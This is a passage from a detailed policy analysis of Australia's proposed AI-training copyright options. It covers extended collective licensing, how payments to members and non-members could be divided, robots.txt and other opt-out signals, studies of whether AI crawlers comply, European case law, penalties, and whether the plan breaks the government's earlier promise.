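Under Article 12, publicity about the licence must start a reasonable time before anyone uses the works. The society does not have to write to each non-member, which would defeat the licence's purpose. The Hobart songwriter might therefore learn about it from an advertisement or never hear of it.

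The society must treat non-members like members. The Nordic photocopying rules extend this to the society's payment scheme and other benefits, as well as the terms the licensee signs. They also let a non-member claim individual payment by proving how much a licensee used their work.

Article 12 requires that non-members be able to exclude their work easily, effectively and at any time. According to Screenrights' *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper October 2025* (2025), some extended licences in Sweden and Norway automatically exclude work where there is special reason to assume that its owner objects. Screenrights thinks a public declaration never to license to AI would count as such a reason. A Norwegian provision on audiovisual works also excludes any work that the user has licensed directly from its author.

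**Oversight of fees.** Nordic law provides for mediation when a collecting society and a user can't agree, and a separate EU directive sets rules on how societies are run and what they must disclose. In Australia, the Copyright Tribunal can already review a society's rates and licence terms, and there is a code of conduct for collecting societies.

The press reports only one of these five, the right to withdraw, as part of the slides, and in an unusual form. An owner can withdraw from the Nordic model by objecting, but under the Australian option the owner would have to protect the work digitally. If the songwriter told APRA AMCOS she wanted no part in AI training but left her songs on an ordinary website, it isn't clear that her objection would count. The reported penalties for ignoring an opt-out would at least give the right some force.

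The reports do not mention a representativeness test, publicity, equal treatment or fee controls. This is weak evidence that the slides omit them, since a short news story would be unlikely to list them all. Officials knew that non-members would need safeguards, because the 2025 consultation paper, in a passage that Screenrights quotes, said an extended licence would need "reasonable protections for the interests of rights holders who are not members", including simple ways to leave or to share in the money.

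Six decades of Nordic use show that collecting societies can license non-members' work without the system collapsing, and Axhamn suggests that extended licensing could be "a fair and balanced mechanism" for machine learning. But the Nordic record may be a limited guide to AI, because the law of the 1960s extended deals that broadcasters had already signed. When legislators moved on to photocopying, they assumed that schools and societies were both ready to make agreements. Australia has no AI deal to extend yet, and APRA AMCOS says no major AI platform has even asked it for a licence.

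An AI company can also avoid a high fee by training in another country, which a Swedish broadcaster could not do because its audience was in Sweden. A model trained on songs can generate new ones that compete with them, which broadcasting a song does not do. Britain has had legislation on extended licensing since 2014, but publishers must still opt in to the collective AI licence that they began to offer there this year.

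### Dividing the money

Screenrights made $43.5 million available to its members in 2024–25. For the educational use of broadcasts, it can pay the owners of the programs that schools used, so the producer of a documentary that many teachers copied should get more.

AI training leaves no comparable record. A developer that kept good files could list the songs in its dataset, but the list wouldn't show how much each song improved the model. All the songs affect the same internal numbers, and each song's effect depends on what else is in the dataset. In principle, a developer could retrain the model without one song and compare the results. Doing this for a million songs would cost far more than any licence fee, and nearly all the differences would be too small to detect.

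So a society would have to base payments on something else it can measure. The Nordic countries had a milder version of this problem with photocopying, because nobody could monitor which pages every school copied. Axhamn writes that schools often paid a lump sum based on rudimentary statistics from a few institutions, and the society decided internally how to divide it. For AI, a society could pay the same amount for each work, or pay by length or existing popularity. It could also give some types of material more weight. Copyright Agency, for example, argues that professionally produced publications are worth more for AI training than online chat.

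The choice can matter more to a non-member than the size of the fee. In an invented example, an AI company pays a music society $10 million for a year, and the society spends 15% of it on administration. The licence covers 800,000 songs after opt-outs. Members wrote 500,000 of them, and 60,000 non-members wrote the other 300,000. Members' songs account for 95% of listening on streaming services. The society finds the owners of a fifth of the non-members' songs, and those songs are, on average, as popular as the rest of the non-members' songs.

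| Invented figures | Equal payment per song | Payment by streams |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Administration (15%) | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Left to divide | $8,500,000 | $8,500,000 |
| Members' share | $5,312,500 | $8,075,000 |
| Non-members' share | $3,187,500 | $425,000 |
| Non-members' money claimed | $637,500 | $85,000 |
| Non-members' money unclaimed | $2,550,000 | $340,000 |
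| Owed to a non-member with 40 songs of average popularity | $425 | about $57 |

In principle, paying by streams and paying the same amount for every song both treat members and non-members equally. Stream counts are arguably a fair measure of what listeners value, but there is no particular reason to think that a model learns more from a hit than from an obscure song, and it might learn less if the hit resembles many other songs. Paying the same amount for every song rewards anyone who uploads a very large number of songs, including AI-generated ones.

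Suppose the society pays equally per song, holds the $2.55 million in unclaimed money for a few years, and then divides it among the owners it has found. Each of their songs would earn $15.18 instead of $10.63, and members, who wrote 62.5% of the songs, would end up with 89% of the money. Under that rule, members would earn more when the society found fewer non-members. The law could instead require the society to spend unclaimed money on grants or return it to the AI company, though a refund would let the company gain from the society's failure to find owners. Press accounts of the slides mention no rule for unclaimed money.

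Finding non-members also costs money. The 60,000 non-members are owed about $53 each under equal payment, or $7 each if paid by streams. If it cost $30 to trace each songwriter, check what they wrote and pay them, on top of the 15%, the total would be $1.8 million. That is more than half of the non-members' share under equal payment and over four times their share by streams. The society could avoid this cost by waiting for people to come forward, but most never would.

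The right to individual payment, which protects non-members in the Nordic photocopying model, would not help the songwriter much, because she would have to prove how far the company had used her songs and she can't see the training data. Screenrights wants Parliament to make developers record and report which works they use, whichever licensing model it picks. With those records, she could at least show that her songs were in the dataset.

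A licence can also cover a work without its owner being paid. Copyright Agency and the school sector have agreed to leave certain classes of website material out of their discussions of value, but teachers can still copy that material without infringing. An AI licence could treat the plumber's pages on blocked drains the same way. Paying nothing for them might be sensible, but "compensation" would then mean legal cover for the company without any payment to the plumber.

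### Two collecting societies, two answers

Screenrights is the main Australian advocate of an extended licence. It gave the government a detailed plan for a general law that would let any suitable society apply for permission to license a class of works for a particular use. The society would need the informed consent of a substantial proportion of its members. It would then apply to a public authority, probably the ACCC, advertise the scheme, negotiate with AI developers and pay both members and non-members. Owners in either group could opt out. Screenrights lists advertising the right to opt out before negotiating the fee, so owners might have to make a first decision without knowing the price.

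A film can involve producers, writers, directors and others with separate rights, and a voluntary licence needs agreement from everyone whose rights it covers. Screenrights' central argument is that such licences stall mostly because owners don't reply, and that chasing them eventually costs more than the licence would earn. An extended licence covers owners who don't reply. This is a good argument if most of those owners would have agreed, but worrying otherwise.

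Between 31 October and 21 November 2025, Screenrights emailed a survey to about 2,300 Australian members and received 291 usable responses (about 13%). It first asked whether they were interested in licensing their work to generative AI companies for fair compensation. Ninety-nine said yes, 88 were unsure and 104 said no.

Screenrights then asked the 187 who had not said no whether they agreed that they had the resources to license directly "and would not want a collective licence". Thirty-three agreed, 54 were unsure and 100 disagreed. Screenrights combines the last two groups to report that 82.3% of members who might license to AI developers were unable to do so directly, or unsure whether they could.

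The arithmetic is right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 53% disagreed. The question also combines two things, so a producer who could easily license directly but would also like a collective licence should have answered "disagree", and Screenrights would have counted that producer as unable to license directly.

In a third question, Screenrights asked whether respondents would support changing the Copyright Act "to facilitate collective licensing". It did not ask those who had already refused to license or who said they could manage alone. Of the 152 who answered, 102 said yes, 44 were unsure and six said no. The supporters make up 35% of all 291 respondents, about the same as the 36% who didn't want to license to generative AI companies at all. The question did not mention non-members. The survey also went only to members, so it can't show what non-members think of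 being covered by an extended licence.

The results do support the more modest claim that many small screen producers who are open to AI licensing don't think they could arrange it themselves. They also give a good reason to reject a statutory licence, which would override the third who don't want to take part in AI licensing. Screenrights draws the same conclusion. It has an interest in the outcome, since it would presumably run the collective licence for film and television, but it also runs several statutory licences and could have asked for another.

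Screenrights' position is partly tactical. It warns that the government, under pressure from technology companies, may return to a text and data mining exception if the creative industries don't develop a workable licensing model.

In the same consultation, Copyright Agency said that an extended licence would bring "limited benefits" for text and images, because it already had voluntary arrangements, and that the administrative costs would be disproportionate to the value of the extra material. The invented music example shows how costs could become disproportionate. The agency said it knew of no Australian AI developer with a licensing need that the market had failed to meet, and asked for a chance to respond if anyone claimed to have one. It accepted that developers may lack an incentive to buy licences when nobody can see what they have copied and they think the legal risk is small. An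 extended licence would make licensing more convenient, but would not by itself give those developers a reason to pay.

Both societies may be right about their own fields. A book usually has fewer copyright owners to consult than a film, and many of them are already members of Copyright Agency. The societies disagree more sharply about what should happen if many owners opt out. The consultation paper warned that the licence might lose too much value to cover its administrative costs, particularly if the owners of the most useful material left. Screenrights replied that this would be the correct result, because nobody has shown that AI companies should get the material against the owners' wishes.

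Under Screenrights' plan, Copyright Agency could decline to apply, and there would be no extended licence for text. The published accounts of the slides don't make clear whether a society could also refuse under the government's option. If a company could pay a central body instead, the society's refusal might make no difference.

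## What a rights holder would have to do to opt out

Both options depend on whether an owner has "digitally protected" a work. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) refers to "digital protections" that would block training, but no press account defines them. The phrase could mean a short notice that anyone can add to a website, or a paywall. If a notice is enough, many owners could opt out in an afternoon and still show their work to the public, but if a paywall is required, they would have to choose between showing their work and protecting it.

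### What could count as digital protection

The likeliest candidate is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's operator puts at a fixed address on the site. Crawlers, the automated programs that visit web pages and download their contents, should read it before anything else, under a convention that dates from 1994. A songwriter who wanted to refuse OpenAI and Anthropic but remain visible in search engines could publish this file:

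```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic. A slash on its own stands for the whole site, so neither crawler should collect anything from it. The asterisk stands for every other crawler, which may visit everything except the drafts folder. The songwriter has therefore refused only OpenAI and Anthropic, and a crawler she has never heard of may collect all her finished songs.

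The file also controls which crawlers visit a site, but she cares about how her work is used. Google collects pages for its search engine with a crawler called Googlebot, and a site that blocks Googlebot may drop out of Google's results. Google therefore offers a separate name, Google-Extended, which no crawler uses and which serves only to allow or refuse AI training. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, promotes a tidier method. The site's operator adds one line to robots.txt, such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no", to specify the permitted uses without naming any crawler.

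Owners can instead attach a notice to a page or a file. The art-sharing site DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag, which goes in a web page's hidden code. Liu, Luo and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024). A server can also send an instruction with an image or a recording, but *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that a redirect from one page to another can lose the owner's preference.

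Under a central register, owners would list their works in a database, and AI companies would have to check their training data against it. The register would need samples of the works and software that recognises copies, because many songs share a title. Somebody would also have to check that people own the works they register. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories call such registries "burdensome". A rule that owners lose control of a work unless they register it would also come close to the formalities that copyright treaties ban.

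Paywalls, logins and bot-blocking software can keep a crawler out even if its operator doesn't want to cooperate. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) distinguishes this enforcement from a declaration in robots.txt and notes that the two can conflict on the same site. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked visitors using two Anthropic crawler names, but only 35 of those sites also refused the same crawlers in robots.txt. A law that recognised only robots.txt would treat nearly all of these sites as unprotected, even though their operators had blocked the crawlers.

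Locking work away suits a newspaper that sells subscriptions, but not a little-known songwriter who wants strangers to find her songs. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare describes the choice for a small site as allowing AI training or losing discoverability. In August 2026 Cloudflare tried to soften that choice by setting disclosure conditions for crawlers that collect for both search and training. A crawler that does not meet them loses access to sites that refuse training. This may help Cloudflare's customers, but it is one company's policy and could change.

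### Protecting a website and protecting a song

Most of these methods protect one location on the internet, but a song is usually in several. One of the Hobart songwriter's songs, for example, is on her own website and a streaming service, a lyrics site has a transcript, and a fan has uploaded a video of her singing it in a pub.

| Where the copy is | Who controls access to it | Does robots.txt on her own website cover it? | Does a notice inside her audio file cover it? | Does a register cover it? |
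|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her website | She or her hosting company | Yes, if the host lets her change the file | Yes | Yes |
| Streaming service | The service | No | Only if the service keeps the notice | Yes |
| Lyrics site | The site's operator | No | No, because someone typed out the words | Only if the register includes the words |
| Fan's video | The fan and the video platform | No | No, because the fan made a new recording | Only if software recognises the live version |

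The streaming service would probably be the smallest risk to her, because it has its own reasons to stop outsiders from downloading its catalogue. The lyrics site is a bigger risk, because its operator earns money from visitors, may want AI chatbots to send more of them, and has no particular reason to refuse training on her behalf.

The German music society GEMA has dealt with part of this problem by contract. Its 2023 terms for online music require licensees to declare that they refuse text and data mining, according to the judgment in its case against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). APRA AMCOS could put a similar term in its own licences. That would cover the streaming service and any licensed lyrics site, but not the fan or an unlicensed lyrics site.

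A society can also object on behalf of its whole repertoire. A later judgment, LG München I (2026), records that a music society declared such a reservation in the legal notice on its own website. The objection then covers the songs wherever they appear. But a crawler collecting pages from a lyrics site would not normally visit the society's website, so the objection would work only if AI companies had to look for it.

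The Australian law would therefore have to specify whether an opt-out covers a work or only one copy of it. If it covered only one copy, the songwriter could lock her own website and the company could still train on the fan's video. If it covered the song everywhere, the company would need to recognise the song in every form. The companies' own argument about the long tail weakens their case here, because a developer that cannot find the owner of a work will also struggle to find out whether that owner has objected somewhere else.

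A partial answer is to exclude copies that the owner never authorised. The EU's equivalent rule covers only works to which the AI developer has lawful access, and accounts of the Australian slides mention no such condition. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories argue that lawful-access requirements "fail to operate as the kind of safeguard they sound like". Anyone can legally watch the fan's video, for example, and nothing on the page indicates that the songwriter did not agree to it.

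### Whether crawlers obey

AI companies say they won't train on sites that refuse them in robots.txt. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple all promise in their documentation to follow the file. Sims objects in Dubbo Photo News that the standard is voluntary, so "we are relying on the AI companies regulating themselves".

Two research teams have tested whether crawlers keep this promise. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University in the United States changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks. The file began with almost no restrictions. It was then changed to ask crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then to stay out of all but one section of the site, and finally to stay out entirely. Eight crawlers, mostly for search engines, were exempt from these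 last two restrictions.

The researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that complied with robots.txt. When robots.txt barred crawlers from the whole site, they could request only that file, so a crawler that requested nothing else would score 100%.

| Crawler | Company | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | 100% |
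| GPTBot | OpenAI | 30.5% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 2.8% |

GPTBot's lower score matters to anyone who wants to protect only part of a site. The Duke result suggests that if the songwriter had blocked her lyrics pages but not her concert dates, GPTBot might have collected both. Apple's score may be unfair, because the file exempted Googlebot but did not mention Applebot. A crawler that follows Googlebot's rules when it finds none of its own would have appeared to violate the file.

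Liu and colleagues set up two small websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, and monitored them for six months, until March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Applebot. Bytespider read it but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

Both teams found that the main training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed a complete ban, and that ByteDance's did not. The tests are more than a year old and cover few sites, but the matching results for OpenAI and Anthropic matter most for Australia because those two companies are lobbying hardest for the change.

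The results are much worse for the bots that AI assistants use to fetch pages when a user asks a question. Liu and colleagues prompted 23 of these crawlers, all run by outside developers, to visit their test sites, and 20 never read robots.txt. These visits are not training, but the fetched text can end up in conversation logs, and some companies train on those logs.

Neither team could say much about crawlers that disguise their identity, because operators choose the name their crawler gives and can pass it off as Googlebot or an ordinary browser. In the Duke test, automated browsers of the kind scrapers often use complied with the full ban in about 1% of their requests.

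An AI developer can also obtain a work without disobeying the file. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many AI developers use as training data, has its own crawler, CCBot. If the songwriter refuses GPTBot but doesn't mention CCBot, OpenAI could still get her lyrics from the archive. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a survey of websites in five European countries, found that among sites that opted out by refusing crawlers, the share that also refused CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

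### How many owners would manage it

Sims writes that "fewer than 40 per cent of the world's most visited domains" use robots.txt, and asks how small media companies could be expected to cope. He gives no source, but the figure probably comes from a July 2025 Cloudflare blog post, which put the share at 37% of "the top 10,000 domains on Cloudflare".

Other counts are far higher. Liu and colleagues identified 51,605 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two years, and 78% of them had a robots.txt file every time Common Crawl checked. *How robots.txt Became the Web's Policy Mess* (2026), a study by the software vendor Thunderbit, found a readable file on 66% of the 10,000 popular domains in a different list. Many of the rest returned no clear response, perhaps because lists of busy domains include addresses that serve advertisements or software updates and have no web pages.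 Among the domains that returned a clear response, 92% had the file.

Sims's figure is therefore probably too low. It also measures the wrong thing, because a site can have a robots.txt file that doesn't mention AI. Cloudflare found that only 7.8% of the files on its list refused GPTBot, which is about 3% of the 10,000 domains. This finding supports Sims's worry better than the figure he used.

Lawenda's survey gives the best picture of ordinary websites. In October 2026 he crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, all of which have had the EU's opt-out rule for years. He counted notices in robots.txt, page tags and several other forms, and found an opt-out on 1.3% of the sites overall. The rate ran from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. (His lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it, so the true rates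 are probably somewhat higher. In a random sample of Slovak domains, the rate was 4.3%, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list.)

The owner of a plumbing website may be happy for chatbots to learn about the business, so a low opt-out rate does not prove that owners tried and failed. But owners with staff and valuable material evidently do use the opt-out. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others, depending on the country, and Lawenda cites earlier research which found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries had blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

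Lawenda's most useful finding for Australia is that opt-outs are far more common when a company sets them by default than when its customers have to switch them on. Across the companies he studied, default refusals reached between 60% and 95% of customers' sites, while refusals that customers had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, introduced a setting in August or September 2026 that refuses AI training unless the shopkeeper changes it. That setting produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs.

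If the big hosting companies refused training by default for Australian customers, much more work would count as protected, and an AI company would gain much less from qualifying under the deals-threshold option. Nearly everything on small websites would probably stay open to training if the hosting companies left that setting off. Parliament would need to decide whether a hosting company's default counts as the owner's decision, a question Lawenda notes is still unsettled in European law.

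Creators often could not make the choice themselves. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, recruited through artists' own networks, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, three-quarters of the artists who hadn't known about it said they were likely to use it. Artists in general may know even less, since the sample was probably more worried about AI than most: well over half already used Glaze, a tool that alters images to disrupt AI training.

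Of the 38 artists who knew about robots.txt and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most commonly because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over its contents. The researchers then checked 1,182 artists' websites, most of which used one of eight hosting companies. Only one of those, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt, and none of its artists had done so. Squarespace let customers refuse AI crawlers with one click, but only 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had done so. Judging by the survey, nearly all of them would have wanted to.

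### Europe's opt-out after seven years

The EU has had an opt-out rule since its 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, without payment, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works that are public online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to reserve it. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

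Seven years on, it is still unclear what "machine-readable" means. Lawenda, citing Lucchi's July 2025 study for the European Parliament, writes that no harmonised standard defines an appropriate opt-out. National laws also differ. German law recognises a reservation for online work only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law specifies no form. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted technical methods between December 2025 and January 2026, but had not published one by October.

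In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that in 2021 compiled a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. LAION had copied one of his pictures from a photo agency's website. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* quotes the agency's terms, which barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose.

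That looks clear enough to a human reader. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that plain language might also be machine-readable, since AI can understand it. In December 2025 the appeal court accepted that the agency's reservation was valid but ruled that it was not machine-readable, as photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reports. The judges did not decide what an owner would have to do today, now that software can interpret text much better than it could in 2021.

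They also held that LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. Even a valid opt-out notice would therefore not have stopped LAION, although AI companies later used the dataset for commercial image generators. An Australian opt-out could be avoided in the same way if a research body could collect protected work and pass it on. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September 2026 and is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

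Courts disagree about robots.txt as well. Lawenda reports that a Budapest court treated it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In a case about a news-monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough. The songwriter's file at the start of this section has the same flaw.

The EU's highest court may soon settle part of this in *Like Company v Google*, a case that a Hungarian website operator brought over the chatbot Gemini. Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered that Article 4 generally allows AI training if the developer has lawful access and the owner has made no appropriate reservation, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026). Judges usually follow such opinions but do not have to.

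The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) argues that Szpunar's reasoning supports letting rights holders reserve their rights in ordinary language in a website's terms, which would be far easier for small owners than using code. Business Standard's *Google Gemini may infringe publishers' rights, EU court adviser says* reports that Google welcomed his view of training and said its publisher controls already let rights holders opt out.

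News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories tell Albanese that Europe's experience shows opt-outs "don't work in practice". That slightly overstates the case, given how many news publishers have posted refusals and how the largest American training crawlers behaved in tests. The European record is much less encouraging for small rights holders. A photographer who relied on a plain written ban has spent years in court over whether it counted.

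Australia could avoid some of this trouble by listing the accepted signals in the law or a regulation from the start, and by accepting plain-language refusals too. AI companies would object that plain-language refusals are harder to detect. That objection would be weak when the refusal is on the page the crawler has just downloaded, because these companies sell software that reads and summarises contracts.

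### Objecting after training

An opt-out can prevent future copying, but it does little about existing models. If a company finishes training a model in February and the songwriter posts a notice in March, deleting her songs from its dataset won't change the model. To remove their influence fully, the company would have to retrain the model without them. Stopping the model from printing her lyrics would be cheaper, but the model would keep whatever else it had learned from her songs.

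The delay can also come from the crawler. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistant and AI search crawlers re-read robots.txt within a week on the sites they checked. Changing the file also does not withdraw copies that Common Crawl or a developer has already collected. The Shoptet shops began refusing AI training in August or September 2026, but an archive from July contains the same pages without the refusal.

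Spawning AI's ai.txt file partly addresses this problem. Developers read the file when they download images or recordings for training, which may be long after someone else compiled the list of links, so the owner's current wishes apply. Australian law could go further and require companies to check for objections again before training each new model. Works whose owners objected late would then be left out of the next model, though not the current one.

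Owners may have a stronger claim if a model can reproduce their work. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in GEMA's case against OpenAI, that song lyrics memorised in a model are copies, and that the text and data mining exception does not cover them. The judgment is under appeal, according to Förster (2026), a German law professor. If Australian courts took the same view, an owner who objected late could complain about the model itself, not just the original download. This would mostly help the writers of famous songs, because a model is less likely to memorise a song that appears on only a few websites. The Hobart songwriter would probably have no memorised copy to complain about.

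### What penalties could achieve

The slides reportedly include penalties for companies that ignore an opt-out. Someone would have to discover the violation before a penalty could apply, and rights holders see very little of how their work is used. A website's server log might show that OpenAI's GPTBot downloaded a page despite an opt-out. It would not show what OpenAI did with the page, or that another developer got the same page from an archive. Many artists who use a hosting company never see a log.

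In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. The European Publishers Council replied that a lack of evidence does not mean that no use occurred. That is true, but a court cannot fine a company without evidence of use.

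A fine has to be larger to deter unlicensed use that is hard to detect and prove. Suppose a licence costs $2 million and there is a 5% chance that anyone could detect and prove unlicensed use. The fine would have to exceed $40 million for ignoring the opt-out to cost more, on average, than buying the licence. If the chance rose to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough. Parliament might find it easier to improve detection than to pass a fine ten times as large.

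One improvement would be to make companies keep records of their training data, as the parliamentary committee suggested, and let a regulator inspect them. Sims would also reverse the burden of proof, so that AI developers "must demonstrate lawful access and use" and publishers need not prove that they tried to prevent it. Companies would then have a reason to keep good records, because they would lose a dispute without them.

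A regulator could also copy the method of Liu and colleagues at very little cost, by setting up ordinary-looking websites with clear refusals and logging which crawlers take the contents anyway. This would catch careless or dishonest crawlers that use their own names, but not a company that bought its data from someone else, so the regulator would still need the records.

A fine also works only on companies that Australia can enforce it against. Anthropic and OpenAI want to build or invest in Australia, so they would have a lot to lose, especially if the penalty included losing permission to train there. An anonymous scraper abroad could ignore the fine, and a developer could later buy the data it had collected. Unless the law made developers check where purchased data came from, the penalties would fall mainly on the companies whose crawlers are already the most likely to obey opt-outs.

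## Is this the exception the government ruled out?

Senators outside the government attacked the slides as soon as they became public. Pocock objected that the proposal reversed copyright's default, and accused the government of telling the public one thing while presenting another in consultation. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the proposal "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on" and "precisely what the government said it had ruled out". Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, objected more to the motive and the secrecy, saying the government appeared to be "secretly consulting on how to appease big tech companies", according to Information Age.

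Cash claims that the plan is an exception and that it is the one the government rejected. These claims need separate answers because a plan could be an exception and still differ from the rejected one.

International Business Times UK reports that ministers deny weakening copyright and that the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, denied that OpenAI had issued an ultimatum. *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rowland's office said it was still consulting.

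Consultation is a reasonable defence up to a point, since a government can test an idea and then drop it. But Rowland's October 2025 media release said the government was "not considering" an exception, which goes further than promising not to pass one. If Cash's description is right, Rowland's department was considering one by September 2026.

### What the government promised

In its October release, the government objected to AI developers using Australian works "for free and without permission". That phrase could rule out any scheme that lacks either payment or permission, or only a scheme that lacks both. On the narrower reading, the government never ruled out paid use without permission.

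Decent evidence supports the narrower reading. In the same release, Rowland asked the reference group to consider a paid collective scheme, and the consultation paper that followed included a statutory licence, which owners cannot refuse. In Rowland's *ABC Radio Interview* the next morning, the presenter asked twice whether authors could stop their books from being used at all. Rowland replied that the Copyright Act offered ways to do so, but that there was "a lot of conjecture" about whether the law was clear enough, which is some way short of a promise that authors could always refuse.

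Feder (2025), in *Copyright Act In Australia Won't Permit Free Use Of Copyright Works*, also described the rejected exception as requiring neither permission nor licence fees. But Feder counted the European Union, whose exception has an opt-out, among the places that already have such an exception. Adding an opt-out would therefore not be enough to distinguish a plan from what the government rejected.

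The promise in the July 2026 speech was stricter. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese promised artists control over training and over "the price and value of their work". In his *Radio interview* with ABC Sydney, he said that using property "without consent and without payment" was a form of theft. The day after the speech, Attorney-General Rowland said in her *Radio interview* on ABC Radio National that the government would not trade away rights holders' "control and payment". She did not directly answer a question about whether a flat fee was possible.

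Creators' groups took this to mean that companies would have to ask first. Two weeks earlier, they had demanded the "right to say yes or no" in an open letter, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie creatives pen open letter calling on government to protect artists' rights* (2026). After the speech, Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said that AI companies "must seek permission and offer payment", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). The record industry association ARIA (2026) said artists would decide what their work was worth, "not the Government and not a technology company".

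People with less at stake understood it similarly. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, wrote that the reforms would expressly prohibit training on Australian works without authorisation. Morrow (2026) concluded in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* that Australia had chosen to require a licence in every case.

These were natural readings, but the speech did not mention permission. "Control" is vaguer than "permission", and a minister could argue that anyone who can object has control. The promise about price is harder to reconcile with an opt-out, because an owner can set a price only if buyers cannot use the work until they pay it.

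Taken literally, the promise would go beyond current law, because many artists have transferred their copyright to a publisher or label and no longer set the price. Albanese was probably using "artist" loosely to mean whoever holds the rights.

### Exception or licence

In copyright law, a licence is permission from the owner, while an exception is a rule that allows use without the owner's permission. Some schemes mix the two, so it helps to ask separately whether a company needs the owner's permission, whether it owes payment for each use, and whether the owner can refuse.

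| Rule | Does the company need the owner's permission? | Does it owe payment for the use? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Yes | Whatever the owner charges | Yes, by doing nothing |
| Plain exception | No | No | No |
| Exception with an opt-out, as in the EU | No | No | Yes, by objecting in the required way |
| Deals-threshold option, once a company has qualified | Only for protected work and work in its deals | Apparently not for other work | Yes, by digitally protecting the work |
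| Collective-licence option | A society agrees for its members; non-members' permission is not needed | Yes, to a society or central body | Yes, by digitally protecting the work |

For an owner without a deal, the deals-threshold option works like the EU's exception. The company can train on the work without asking or paying, and must stop only if the owner has objected in the required way. Unlike in the EU, the company must first buy licences from others, but that is a condition of using the exception, and such conditions are common. The EU's exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, and Australia's fair dealing exceptions cover only fair uses.

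If International Business Times UK is wrong about payment, the option would be a paid exception with an opt-out.

The collective-licence option is harder to classify. It is a licence for members, who have authorised their society to act for them, but for non-members the law supplies the permission. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats extended collective licensing as a kind of licensing, but calls a statutory licence or levy that owners cannot refuse "a broad exception with remuneration". If AI companies could pay a standard fee to a central body without any society's agreement, the Australian option would be closer to such an exception, but with an opt-out.

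### The critics' argument step by step

Pocock and Cash made their case in a few sentences. Set out in full, it needs roughly these steps:

1. The government ruled out letting AI companies train on work without its owner's permission.
2. Both options would let companies do that.
3. A chance to opt out is not the same as being asked for permission.
4. Paying for the work does not supply the missing permission.
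5. So both options are what the government ruled out.

A defender of the plan can challenge the starting point by reading October's promise more narrowly, as a rejection only of training that was both free and without permission. This argument works fairly well for the collective-licence option, because the company pays. It fails for the deals-threshold option if owners without deals get nothing, because paying News Corp, for example, does not compensate a photographer who has no deal.

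The claim that both options allow training without permission can also be challenged, because under the collective-licence option a society negotiates for the whole industry. Its members have a strong incentive to seek good terms, so the terms may be fair to the Hobart songwriter, but she still hasn't agreed to them. Under the deals-threshold option, there is no society to consent on her behalf.

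Defenders have a better argument, which is that an opt-out with real penalties might give a songwriter more control in practice than present law does. She has a right to refuse now, but she can hardly use it because she can't see training data or afford to sue, and the copying may happen in another country. Albanese himself said that artists don't have "sufficient control" over AI training anywhere.

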